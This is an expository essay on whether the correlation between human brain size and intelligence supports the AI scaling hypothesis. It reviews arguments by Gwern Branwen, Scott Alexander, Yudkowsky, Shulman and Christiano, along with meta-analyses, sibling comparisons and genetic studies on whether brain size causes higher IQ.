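# The correlation between brain size and intelligence in humans as evidence for the scaling hypothesis

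## The argument from brain size to artificial intelligence

People with larger brains score slightly higher, on average, on intelligence tests. The correlation is about 0.24 in the largest meta-analyses of brain-scan studies. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if a larger brain makes a person somewhat more intelligent, a larger artificial network should be more intelligent than a smaller one. They use the correlation, together with comparisons between animal species, to support the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple neural networks become more intelligent mainly by growing in size, data and computation, without new design principles.

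An artificial neural network is a computer program that passes signals through many simple connected units. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and people often compare them with synapses, the junctions between brain cells. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters until the network predicts its data well.

Spelled out in steps, the argument from human brains goes like this:

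1. People with larger brains tend to score higher on intelligence tests.
2. Part of that tendency is causal: the extra brain tissue itself raises the scores.
3. All human brains share roughly one design, so a large one differs from a small one mainly in how much tissue it has.
4. Adding neural tissue to a fixed design therefore adds intelligence.
5. Artificial networks also consist of many similar units in a repeated design, so making them larger should add intelligence too.

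Scans and family studies can test the claims about people. The claim that brains share a design is more of an assumption, and the move to artificial networks is an analogy, which could fail even if all the claims about brains were true. Conversely, artificial networks might gain from size even if the human correlation came entirely from something else, such as childhood nutrition.

The strength of the argument also depends on which conclusion someone draws from it. The weak conclusion is that enlarging a fixed design increases intelligence by some amount. The strong conclusion is that intelligence depends mostly on size and little on differences in design. Much of the disagreement below is between people who all accept the weak conclusion.

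### The measures

A correlation (r) measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from -1 to 1. Goriely (2024), in a Gresham College lecture, explains that researchers usually find a population in which they can measure both brain size and intelligence, then look for a trend using Karl Pearson's method of linear correlation. Squaring r gives the share of variance that the two quantities have in common, so an r of 0.24 means they share about 6% of their variance.

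The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of spread in a population. Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points. At an r of 0.24, people whose brains are one SD larger than average score about 0.24 SDs, or 3.6 IQ points, above average. Psychologists also use g, the general factor of intelligence, to describe the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

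On the machine side, the matching tool is the scaling law, a fitted formula that gives a network's prediction error from its size, data or computation. It is usually a power law. For OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the essayist Gwern Branwen works in *The Scaling Hypothesis* with the formula

L = 2.57 × C^(-0.048)

where L is the error and C is the computation that went into training, in petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second). GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, which gives an error of about 1.73. A thousand times more computation would bring that down to about 1.24. The exponent is tiny, so the gains are steady but expensive: ten times the computation lowers the error by about a tenth.

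### Gwern Branwen's two versions

In "The Scaling Hypothesis", written in 2020 soon after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern Branwen presents intelligence as "just" simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a scale nobody had yet reached. Branwen argues that powerful networks are scaled-up weak ones, in the same way that "human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains".

That is a comparison between species, and the essay's argument does not use the correlation between brain size and IQ. Branwen mentions differences between people when making a separate point, that nearly everyone handles everyday actions equally well but people differ on rare and novel choices, where a single bad decision can put someone in jail. Branwen suggests this may be why humans have such large brains when chimpanzees manage so many ordinary activities with much smaller ones.

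Branwen also uses the labels "strong" and "weak" scaling hypothesis in a different sense. In the strong version, one scalable design is enough, and sophisticated behaviour emerges as it grows. In the weak version, which Branwen attributes to the AI company DeepMind, researchers must still invent the right algorithms for each part of a mammal-like brain, though each part can then scale.

Branwen added differences between humans to the argument a year later, in the newsletter *May 2021 News* (2021), in one very long, dense sentence called "The Master Synthesis". Branwen offered it "as a speculation" because recent human brain-imaging studies, comparisons across species and work on artificial networks seemed to be converging.

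Branwen's argument begins with a theory of learning in which intelligence consists of running small programs, with a preference for simple ones, and the best way to find such programs is to search with a network that has far more parameters than the task requires. In such a network, the error changes smoothly as the parameters change, so small adjustments lead steadily towards better settings. The network also contains many "lottery-ticket" subnetworks, small parts whose random starting values happen to suit the problem. Averaging over many of them brings the whole network closer to the ideal way of weighing evidence, and it shifts from memorising examples to learning general rules. Branwen supposes that large numbers of similar neurons could do all this with any rough equivalent of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how much each parameter contributed to an error and corrects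 it.

Branwen then claims that an animal's brain must first use neurons for basic tasks, and that flexible behaviour draws on what is "left over". Branwen uses this to explain the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body.

Branwen holds that g is real, and that it is the overall "pool" of neural resources in a person's brain, "ie. total compute". The pool depends on how many neurons there are, how densely they are packed, how well the brain resists damage and infection, and on myelination, the fatty insulation that speeds signals along nerve fibres. All of these depend on the healthy development of the whole body, so a harmful mutation almost anywhere can reduce g a little, which is what Branwen means by "a huge mutational target". Brain regions specialise, so a test that draws on several of them also depends on how well the brain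 coordinates them. Where a task needs few regions, or people are already close to the best possible score, g becomes hard to detect and task-specific influences dominate.

Branwen's list doesn't include brain volume. A scan of volume would capture the pool only in part, mostly through the number of neurons, so the Master Synthesis predicts only a modest correlation with g. But the theory also makes it harder to infer the effect of size from that correlation. If good general health produces brains that are both larger and better insulated, volume could correlate with g while contributing little to it.

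### Why more neurons might help

*Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, compares brains and machines more directly (read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2025). Alexander starts from three observations. Across animals, the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex predicts intelligence better than brain size does, most obviously in crows and parrots, whose tiny brains hold very many tiny neurons. Humans with bigger brains have higher IQs on average. AIs with more parameters do better on benchmarks. Alexander notes that he knew of no one who had checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons, so he assumes it on common-sense grounds.

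The animal evidence supports a correlation between neuron count and intelligence better than it supports a causal link. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* makes this distinction and reports a small test in which 83 people read descriptions of how four unnamed species behave in the wild. One bird and one primate had similar neuron counts, and the other bird and primate had twice as many. Participants judged the animals with more neurons to be more intelligent overall. They rated neither birds nor primates higher as a group, as one would expect if neuron count matters more than the type of brain. But the test covered only four species, and the ratings differed largely because of one conspicuous behaviour, tool use, in the animals with more neurons. Alexander had earlier concluded, in Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019), that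 quick and efficient communication between neurons matters as well as their number.

Alexander is puzzled about why the number of neurons should matter at all. Extra neurons might store extra facts, but facts don't help with a typical IQ question, which requires finding the next shape in a pattern within a minute. He considers whether a bigger brain just has a bigger region for matching patterns, but decides that this leaves open why a bigger region would work better. Remembering more patterns doesn't seem to be the answer either, because a genius who has seen few such puzzles still does better than someone who has practised on thousands and has far more patterns stored.

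Alexander's best guess draws on two ideas from research on artificial networks. Polysemanticity means that one neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. This is possible through superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting their patterns overlap. The overlap makes the representations less precise, and Alexander suggests that a brain with more neurons needs less of it. Solving a puzzle means searching a large space of possible answers before the mental representation of the problem degrades into noise. Cleaner representations would make the search more accurate and give it longer to run.

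A friend of Alexander's gave a second answer, from mathematics. Almost any curve can be approximated by adding up simple waves, and a better approximation takes more and finer waves. A system with just enough components has to find the one combination that works. If it is "overcomplete", meaning it has more components than it needs, many combinations work and it finds a good one sooner, especially when the data are noisy. The friend added that when a system is too small, learning to solve one problem can spoil its solution to another.

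Both answers are plausible, and both began as accounts of artificial networks or of mathematics in general. They describe how brains and machines could benefit from size in the same way, but they add no evidence that brains actually do, beyond the correlation they are meant to explain.

### Yudkowsky, Shulman and Christiano

The argument predates GPT-3. It appeared in a discussion at Econlib (2013) that grew out of a debate on superintelligence between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. One contributor noted that human intelligence varies with brain size, and that ten times as many neurons would be far outside the observed human range. The contributor argued that a machine could surpass all humans just by having more of what already varies between them.

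Yudkowsky was more guarded in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his report of the same year on how much extra intelligence comes from investing in a mind. He cites the human correlation, at about 0.3, but draws little from it because childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites could produce it. He infers only that the mathematician John von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the average size, and that a brain 25% larger than average can't by itself produce superintelligence, since some people have brains that large.

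Chimpanzee brains are about a quarter the size of ours, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the gap between the two species to better algorithms. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so he argues that humans would have evolved in much less time if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, had been enough. He also draws on the Jevons paradox from economics, in which cheaper lighting, for example, may lead people to buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. A brain with a more efficient algorithm could do its old work with less tissue and shrink. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms had increased the benefit of a larger brain. He therefore accepts the weak conclusion, since he expects that a researcher with three times the cranial volume would make quite a large difference, but he rejects the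 strong one.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI and evolution, comes closer to making the full argument. In a written exchange with Yudkowsky in September 2021, he discussed what biology implies for the idea that scaling will lead to human-level AI. He put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4 after correcting for error in the tests, and noted that volume accounts for only a minority of the genetic influences on ability. He suggested that the rest might come from harmful mutations and from inherited differences in attention to learning, length of childhood and motivation to think things through. He matched these to model size, experience and reward in machine learning. "I lean towards it," he wrote, "although it's not cleanly and conclusively shown."

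The scaling hypothesis covers data and computation as well as size, so Shulman's version of the argument does not need the strong conclusion about brain volume. It does need the remaining differences in intelligence between people to resemble differences in training rather than in design, and the correlation provides no evidence either way about that.

In a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman bases the case for scaling on a comparison between species. Humans have brains more than three times as large as chimpanzees' and a longer childhood, which Shulman likens to a bigger model with more training time. Shulman uses the human correlation later, when Patel asks why evolution did not make everyone even more intelligent. Shulman takes r to be 0.25 to 0.3 and one SD of brain size to be about 10%. Doubling the brain would then increase its size by roughly eight SDs, and 8 × 0.25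 gives two SDs of cognitive ability, or 30 IQ points. Shulman considers this gain modest, given that the larger brain would have used 40% of the body's energy instead of 20% when famine and infection killed a great many people. The calculation treats the whole correlation as causal and assumes that it stays linear far beyond the size of any healthy human brain.

Those figures help answer the objection that size can't be most of what matters if brain volume shares only a few per cent of its variance with intelligence. A factor can't explain much variation if it hardly varies. Pupils in one school get nearly the same number of lessons, so the number of lessons explains little of the difference in their marks, yet halving it would hurt everyone. The case for scaling depends on how much intelligence changes with each step in size, and how far that relationship can justifiably be extrapolated.

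But the small range of human brain sizes also weakens the argument. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) notes that a visible difference in intelligence between species takes a great many extra neurons, yet people differ widely in intellectual performance. Under the GPT-3 formula above, 10% more computation lowers the error by about 0.5%. Nobody can convert that into IQ points, but it would be surprising if such a small change explained much of the difference between people.

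In another exchange of September 2021, with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said that the gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is roughly what the effect of brain size within humans would predict, with a modest allowance for culture. He put the predicted gap at about four SDs, which would place a chimpanzee level with a human of IQ 40. (Shulman's figures, applied to a threefold difference in brain size, give roughly three SDs.) Christiano had expected chimpanzees to fall far below this prediction, and called the result a "sanity-check" that made him take the "mostly hardware" view more seriously. Of these writers, he comes closest to using the human data to support the strong conclusion.

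Yudkowsky doubted that the comparison was fair, because people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains and so show little about what a healthy, scaled-down human brain would do. He also asked why elephants, with brains three to four times as heavy as ours, had not become more intelligent than us, and why large dinosaurs, for which a bigger brain would have been a relatively small burden, had never evolved one. Christiano answered that elephants need big brains mostly to run big bodies, and that primates and birds had both been growing their brains unusually fast long before humans appeared. He conceded, though, that he might be lumping size together with "algorithmic improvements that are closely correlated with size in practice". This weakens the argument, because comparing people with one another was attractive for holding the brain's design fixed, and nobody knows that the design stays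 fixed between chimpanzees and humans.

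## Brain scans and intelligence tests

Researchers measure the size of a living brain with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). In the largest studies, the scanner divides the head into cubes about a millimetre across. Software then sorts each cube into grey matter (which includes the cell bodies of neurons), white matter (the insulated fibres that connect them) or fluid, and adds up the cubes. Some teams count only grey and white matter, while others include the fluid. The choice has little effect on how people rank by brain size, since totals with and without fluid correlated at 0.91 in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019).

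Each participant also takes an intelligence test, which can range from a few questions on a touchscreen to a battery of subtests lasting over an hour. The researchers then calculate r, usually after adjusting for age and sex.

Willerman, Schultz and colleagues (1991), in *In Vivo Brain Size and Intelligence*, reported the first MRI study of brain size and intelligence. They scanned 40 psychology students, gave them four subtests of the Wechsler intelligence scale, and found a correlation of 0.51 between IQ and brain size adjusted for body size. Among the 20 women, the correlation was 0.35, which was not statistically significant. With only 40 people, the overall result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.71. Other early results varied just as widely, and Ritchie, Booth and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond a bigger brain*, cite one as low as 0.07.

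### How the estimate fell

A meta-analysis pools many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The psychologist Michael McDaniel published one in 2005 that covered 1,530 healthy people in 37 samples. The average correlation between brain size and intelligence was 0.29, or 0.33 after a statistical correction explained below.

Ten years later, Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015) analyzed a much larger dataset in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*. It covered 88 studies with 148 samples and over 8,000 people, some of whom had clinical conditions. They also asked researchers for unpublished results. Their estimated correlation of 0.24 is based on the 120 samples, totaling 6,778 people, that had scores for overall intelligence.

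The average correlation was 0.30 in the 53 samples with published correlations and 0.17 in the 67 with unpublished ones. Selective reporting could produce this gap. A study of 40 people reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only if its correlation exceeds about 0.31. If the true value is 0.24, every significant result from a study that size is an overestimate, and leaving out the non-significant results removes the lower estimates that would balance it.

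The same process can explain why the correlations have shrunk over time. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, found that correlations for healthy people fell by about 0.005 per year of publication, or 0.15 over thirty years. They attribute this to a "decline effect", in which small early studies overestimate the effect and larger ones later correct them. Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes, Power, and Biases in Intelligence Research*, examined 131 meta-analyses, in which the median study had 60 participants. They found no convincing decline effect in the field as a whole, but smaller studies did tend to report larger effects.

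### The case for 0.40

Gignac and Bates (2017) argue in *Brain volume and intelligence* that the 2015 estimate is too low. They estimated a correlation of 0.31 from 32 samples of healthy adults in the same collection, 1,758 people in total.

One of their objections is that illness can lower patients' test scores by different amounts, which would blur any relationship with brain size. This is reasonable, but illness turned out to have little effect on the correlation. In the 2022 data, it was 0.24 for healthy samples and 0.21 for patients, and the difference was not statistically significant.

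Range restriction matters more. Many studies recruit university students, whose IQs differ less from one another than those of the whole population. When scores are bunched together, the same relationship with brain size produces a lower correlation. The standard correction is

r_c = r × U / √(1 − r² + r² × U²)

where U is the population's SD divided by the sample's. Suppose a group of students has an IQ SD of 12 instead of 15, and a correlation of 0.24. U is then 1.25 and the corrected correlation is about 0.30. The correction assumes that the relationship is equally steep and equally noisy among the people who are missing from the sample. It also requires the sample's SD, which many papers omit. Pietschnig's team left the correction out in 2015 for that reason, but Gignac and Bates recovered nearly all the missing figures for their 32 samples, some by emailing the original researchers.

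They mainly argue that weaker intelligence tests lower the measured correlation. They graded each study by how many tests it used, how many kinds of ability the tests covered and how long they took. An "excellent" measure of g has nine or more tests of at least three kinds of ability and takes 40 minutes or longer. Raven's matrices, a well-known puzzle test, can take that long but is rated only "fair", because it is a single test of a single ability and correlates with g at about 0.68. If the true correlation between brain volume and g were 0.40, and brain volume were related to Raven's scores only through g, a study using Raven's would find a correlation of about 0.40 × 0.68, or 0.27.

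The corrected correlations were 0.23 for fair measures of intelligence, 0.32 for good ones and 0.39 for excellent ones. Gignac and Bates conclude that the correlation is best described as about 0.40. They add that even excellent measures contain some random error, which they had not corrected for.

This kind of correction suits the argument about AI because the scaling hypothesis concerns general ability, and the noise in a short test has nothing to do with whether brain tissue contributes to that ability. But the 0.39 correlation comes from only 13 samples, totaling 565 people. As Gignac and Bates acknowledge, their grading is subjective, and studies with longer tests may also have had more experienced testers.

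### Running every reasonable analysis

The disagreement is largely about which choices to make, so Pietschnig and colleagues set out in 2022 to try them all. They added 57 new studies to 86 from the earlier collection (they mention only the 86 in their abstract). This gave them 194 independent samples, totaling more than 26,000 people, with scores for overall intelligence.

They then listed the choices a competent researcher might make. Three choices determine which data to include: adults, children or both; healthy people, patients or both; and excellent tests, weaker tests or both. These give 27 possible sets of data. There are also four ways to express each correlation and four ways to average them, which makes 27 × 4 × 4 = 432 analyses. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, with most in the 0.20s.

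For healthy people, the average correlation was 0.24, or 0.29 after correcting for range restriction. The uncorrected average also varied with test quality, from 0.31 in the 51 healthy samples with excellent tests to 0.19 in the 48 with good tests. Fair tests were an exception to the pattern of higher correlations with better tests. Their average was 0.33, but there were only seven such samples and the margin of error ran from 0.16 to 0.47.

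Pietschnig and colleagues use these results to answer Gignac and Bates. None of the 432 analyses gave a correlation as high as 0.40. The highest correlation, 0.37, came from an analysis that followed almost the same choices as Gignac and Bates but included only children and adolescents. With all ages included, those choices gave 0.34. The team also drew 100,000 random subsets of the healthy samples, and three quarters of the subsets gave an average correlation below 0.26.

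The strongest point in this reply is the fall from 0.39 to 0.34, because it came from applying nearly the same standards to more data. An analysis isn't wrong just because its result is at the edge of a range, especially when many of the other 431 were designed to include weaker tests or to omit the correction for range restriction. Random subsets of one collection will also cluster around that collection's average, so the clustering shows that no single study drives the result, but it doesn't establish which tests or corrections are best.

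The two teams also disagree about publication bias. Gignac and Bates found no sign of it. Pietschnig and colleagues reply that Gignac and Bates included unpublished results in their checks, which can hide the bias, and used methods that are poor at detecting exaggeration in small studies. In the larger collection, methods designed to detect such exaggeration suggested that 20 to 44 low results were missing and lowered the estimated correlation to about 0.20 or 0.21. Methods based only on the pattern of significance levels showed no bias and gave estimates of 0.22 to 0.26.

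However, the team entered a correlation as zero when a paper described it as non-significant without giving the number and the paper's authors did not reply. They did this for 30 of their 454 correlations. If the true values were mostly small but positive, this made the average slightly too low.

### Large single studies

A single large study avoids many of these difficulties because everyone has the same kind of scan and takes the same tests. The main one is UK Biobank, a health project that recruited half a million British adults aged 40 to 69 and has scanned tens of thousands of them.

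Nave and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance, so they could not choose a method after seeing the results. They had 13,608 participants, about 70% more than all earlier studies combined. The study's weakness was its intelligence test, which had 13 reasoning questions and a two-minute limit. After controlling for sex, age, height and 40 measures of genetic ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and test score. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 points on an IQ scale.

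Brain volume accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores beyond what the controls explained. That is less than the square of 0.19 (about 3.6%) because brain volume is correlated with sex and height.

People who took the test twice often got rather different scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between sittings. Dividing the 0.19 correlation between brain size and test scores by the square root of 0.60 corrects for this unreliability and gives about 0.25. The relationship also seemed to weaken or disappear at the extremes of brain size and test scores, so extrapolating it to much larger brains may be unreliable.

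*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used a later release of the data with four tests: visual patterns, verbal and numerical reasoning, matching symbols to digits, and joining numbers and letters in alternating order. Cox and colleagues estimated g from what the four tests had in common, which removes much of the error specific to each test. The analysis included 18,426 people with a scan and at least one test score, of whom 8,092 had complete data. After adjusting for age, sex and head position in the scanner, they found a correlation of 0.276 between brain size and g, with a margin of error of 0.024.

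These two results come from overlapping groups of people, so they don't independently confirm each other. But the overlap makes the comparison useful, because the participants and scanners were much the same and the correlation was higher when the researchers measured g from several tests. Nave and colleagues' figure rose only to 0.21 without the control for height, so height explains little of the gap. The comparison supports Gignac and Bates's view that good tests matter, though 0.276 is still well short of 0.40. Neither team corrected for range restriction, and Nave and colleagues note that better-off people were over-represented among their participants, so the figure for the whole population could be somewhat higher.

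More recent work has focused on where in the brain the relationship is strongest. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* (2025) covers 40,383 UK Biobank participants and two Scottish cohorts. An earlier version, *Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations* (2024), gives an association of 0.178 between g and the total volume of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. This figure does not directly update the 0.276, because it excludes white matter and deeper brain structures.

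This evidence best fits a correlation a little below 0.3 between brain size and well-measured general intelligence in healthy adults. The often-cited 0.24 is the average researchers find with the tests they actually use. Reaching 0.40 requires the best tests, a correction for range restriction, and little or no publication bias, and even then the larger collection of studies gives a lower correlation.

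### What a correlation of 0.24 means

The table converts the main estimates into shared variance and a slope, which is the number of IQ points that go with one extra SD of brain volume.

| Estimate | r | Shared variance | IQ points per SD of brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pietschnig and colleagues, healthy people | 0.24 | 6% | 3.6 |
| Cox and colleagues, g from four tests | 0.28 | 8% | 4.1 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, healthy people, corrected for range | 0.29 | 8% | 4.4 |
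| Pietschnig and colleagues, same but excellent tests only | 0.34 | 12% | 5.1 |
| Gignac and Bates, preferred figure | 0.40 | 16% | 6.0 |

The shared variance is the fraction of the spread in IQ that goes along with the spread in brain volume. It is 6%, so nearly all of the spread in IQ goes along with something else. The slope measures how much higher people score, on average, when their brains are larger by a given amount. In Cox and colleagues' sample, the average brain was 1,170 cubic centimetres and one SD was 111, so a correlation of 0.24 means that a brain about 9.5% larger than average goes with 3.6 more IQ points.

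A factor can have a large effect and still explain little of the variance, as school lessons do with pupils' marks. If human brains varied twice as much in size, and each cubic centimetre still went with the same number of IQ points, the variance shared by brain size and IQ would more than triple.

If two people's IQs differ by 10 points, brain size accounts on average for 1.6 points of the gap if the shared variance is 16%, or 0.6 points if it is 6%. Pietschnig and colleagues give 2.4 and 0.9 points for the same example, but those figures are 16% and 6% of 15, not of 10. The correct figures are averages over many such pairs. In any particular pair, the person with the higher IQ may well have the smaller brain.

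Brain volume is almost useless for judging individuals. A guess at someone's IQ, made without any information about them, has a typical error of 15 points. Knowing their brain volume reduces that to about 14.6, assuming a correlation of 0.24. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58% of the time. *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* (2024) likewise notes that Nave and colleagues' result describes a trend in a population and does not necessarily help to predict one person's score.

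Other features of the brain also help predict intelligence. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 672 people in their seventies in which brain size alone accounted for about 12% of the variance in g, while a combination of measures, including the condition of the white matter, accounted for up to 21%. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, caution that overall size does not show how complex a brain is.

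Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues warned in their 2015 meta-analysis that the evidence does not justify treating brain size as an "isomorphic proxy" (a one-to-one stand-in) for differences in human intelligence, however tempting it is to interpret the correlation in light of human evolution and differences between species. This counts against the strong conclusion, that intelligence is mostly a matter of size. It leaves the weak one open, since extra tissue could help a little even if brain size is a poor measure of intelligence. The title of the University of Vienna's press release about the meta-analysis, *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs*, goes too far in the other direction, because a correlation of 0.24 can neither establish nor rule out that larger brains cause higher scores.

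## Family, genetic and clinical evidence on cause

The scaling argument holds only if extra brain tissue raises intelligence, but the correlation could arise in other ways. Some families may give their children both better food and better schooling. An illness could stunt one child's brain and separately lower that child's test scores. Intelligent people may tend to have children with large-brained people, so their children inherit genes for both traits even though neither trait affects the other. The same gene could also affect brain size and intelligence by separate routes. Finally, being intelligent or staying in school longer could make the brain grow.

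### Comparing siblings

Siblings usually share parents and a home, so differences between families can't explain any link between brain size and test scores within sibling pairs. Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues (2000), in *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, measured several brain structures in 36 pairs of siblings, gave them a varied set of mental tests, and correlated the brain differences within pairs with the differences in scores. The correlation for general ability was essentially zero. The only positive result was that siblings with a larger prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, did somewhat better on the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the word's meaning.

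At the time, scan studies of unrelated people were reporting an average correlation of about 0.4. Schoenemann and colleagues concluded that non-genetic influences contributed to this correlation. They thought the direct genetic link might be quite small but strong enough to explain why human brains evolved to be larger, since natural selection can build on slight advantages over many generations.

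With 36 pairs, a result of zero is compatible with any true correlation between about -0.33 and 0.33. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.4 about two times in three, but would detect one of 0.18 less than one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18 would require about 240 pairs. The result is therefore evidence against a large correlation, but it does little to confirm or rule out a small one.

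The figure of 0.18 comes from *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019), which used scans and test scores from 1,022 people in the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study that recruited many twins and siblings. Within families, brain volume and intelligence correlated at 0.18 after a correction for measurement error. Repeating the analysis with head circumference instead of scans, in 2,698 people from a Minnesota study of twins and families, gave 0.19. Chance alone would produce a correlation as large as either of these less than one time in a thousand.

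If siblings resemble each other about as much in brain size as in IQ, a within-family correlation of 0.18 means that an extra SD of brain volume is associated with 2.7 more IQ points. The best population figure to compare this with is the correlation between brain size and well-measured intelligence, because much of the testing error has been removed from it too. That correlation is a little below 0.3, so roughly two-thirds of it seems to remain within families. The rest may come from differences between families, but the samples and tests differed too much for the fraction to be exact.

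Sibling comparisons also control for how parents choose partners, which can create a correlation between brain size and intelligence in the population but not among siblings. *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* (Lee and Morris, 2025), a review co-written by James Lee, who led the 2019 study, explains why. If intelligent people have been choosing large-brained partners for generations, many parents will carry both genes for larger brains and genes for higher intelligence. But a parent passes on only one of the two copies at each place in the genome, at random, and the draws at distant places are independent. A child who gets the brain-enlarging copy is therefore no more likely than a brother or sister to get the intelligence-raising copy somewhere else.

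A sibling comparison can't rule out an illness that affected only one sibling, or a single gene with separate effects on brain size and intelligence. It also can't show which trait affects the other.

### What genetic studies add

A genome-wide association study tests millions of places where people's DNA differs to see which variants are associated with higher or lower levels of a trait. Lee and Morris compare inheritance to a controlled experiment because children inherit variants at random. However, a variant may appear to affect IQ only because it is more common in advantaged families. Lee and Morris cite a study in which a genetic score for IQ kept about 80% of its predictive effect after the researchers controlled for the parents' scores, so most of its effect seems to be causal.

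Lee and colleagues used such studies to estimate a genetic correlation of 0.41 between intracranial volume and years of education. A genetic correlation measures the degree to which the variants that affect one trait also affect another. Researchers can collect years of education from very large numbers of people, but it is an imperfect substitute for intelligence because it also depends on persistence, interests and money. *Associations Between Polygenic Scores for Cognitive and Non-cognitive Factors of Educational Attainment*, a study of American adolescents, found that genetic scores for both the cognitive and the non-cognitive side of education were associated with larger brains. The cognitive association was stronger, but some of the 0.41 may have little to do with intelligence.

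A genetic correlation between brain size and intelligence doesn't show which trait affects the other. To infer the direction, Lee and colleagues relied on an asymmetry. If brain size affects intelligence, every variant that enlarges the brain should also raise intelligence a little. But a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, because it might work in another way, such as by improving the connections between neurons.

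The Latent Causal Variable method, which the geneticists Luke O'Connor and Alkes Price published in 2018, measures this asymmetry across the whole genome, including variants too weak to identify one by one. It works like this:

1. Assume that a hidden variable produces the entire genetic correlation, r_g, between two traits.
2. Let q₁ be the hidden variable's genetic correlation with the first trait (brain size) and q₂ its genetic correlation with the second (education), so that q₁ × q₂ = r_g.
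3. If brain size is itself the cause, the hidden variable is simply brain size, and q₁ is 1. If the traits just share some genes, with no asymmetry, q₁ and q₂ are equal.
4. Estimate q₁ and q₂ by checking whether variants with large effects on brain size tend to have proportionate effects on education, and whether the same is true in reverse.
5. Express the asymmetry as the genetic causality proportion, x, where q₂ / q₁ = r_g^x.

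An x of 0 means no asymmetry, and an x of 1 means that brain size accounts for all of the shared genetic influence. Lee and colleagues found 0.72. With an r_g of 0.41, this makes q₁ about 0.88 and q₂ about 0.46, so the hidden variable is close to brain size but not identical to it. An x of 0.72 doesn't mean that brain size explains 72% of the variation in education, because x could be 1 even if brain size had only a tiny influence. The estimate also relied on genetic data on head size from only about 10,000 people, a small sample for this kind of work.

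The sibling and genetic methods partly cover each other's weaknesses:

| Rival explanation | Sibling comparison | Genetic asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Upbringing that siblings share | Rules it out | Counts against it, though some family influence can leak in |
| Illness or nutrition that differs between siblings | Leaves it open | Counts against it |
| Parents who match on both traits | Rules it out | Leaves it open, and matching can distort the result |
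| Genes with separate effects on both traits | Leaves it open | Counts against it |
| Intelligence or schooling that enlarges the brain | Leaves it open | Counts against it |

### Larger genetic studies

*Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes shared* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2020) combined data on 47,316 people and compared them with a study of intelligence in 269,867, which allowed a test of intelligence itself. The genetic correlation between brain volume and intelligence was 0.24, and with education it was 0.22, about half of what Lee's team had found. Earlier estimates, cited in *Intelligence, educational attainment, and brain structure in those at familial high‐risk*, were 0.29 for IQ and 0.34 for education. The square of 0.24 is about 6%, so the great majority of the genetic variation in intelligence is unrelated to overall brain size.

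Jansen and colleagues identified 24 variants with clear effects on brain volume, and all 24 had an effect in the same direction on intelligence. Of 243 variants with clear effects on intelligence, only 151 (62%) had an effect in the same direction on brain volume. Some of this gap could come from sample size, because the intelligence study was more than five times as large and so could get the direction of a small effect right more often. Lee and Morris also report that the perfect agreement among the brain-volume variants weakens once larger studies add more of them.

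This team and a later one used Mendelian randomization, which treats genetic variants as a natural experiment. If brain size raises intelligence, variants that enlarge the brain more should also raise intelligence more, and the ratio of the two effects gives the size of the causal effect. The method assumes that the variants affect intelligence only through brain size. Jansen and colleagues estimated that an extra SD of brain volume raises intelligence by 0.154 SDs, or 2.3 IQ points. They also ran the analysis in reverse and found that intelligence had nearly as large an effect on brain volume, at 0.139.

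Nawaz, Einarsson and colleagues (2022), in *Thirty novel sequence variants impacting human intracranial volume*, studied 79,174 people and used 64 genetic variants that together explained 5% of the variation in intracranial volume. They estimated the effect of intracranial volume at 0.102 SDs on g, or 1.5 IQ points, and 0.073 SDs on education. The estimated effects in the reverse direction were larger, at 0.190 for cognitive performance and 0.264 for education.

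These reverse effects are hard to accept as causal. The skull reaches nearly its full size long before most people leave school, so extra years of education can't do much to enlarge the space inside it. More likely, some genetic variants affect brain growth and intelligence separately, or parents who carry variants associated with education also raise their children in ways that help the brain grow. Either could also inflate the forward estimates. Nawaz and colleagues ran a standard check on those estimates and found no sign of separate effects, but they acknowledge that nobody can fully verify that there are none.

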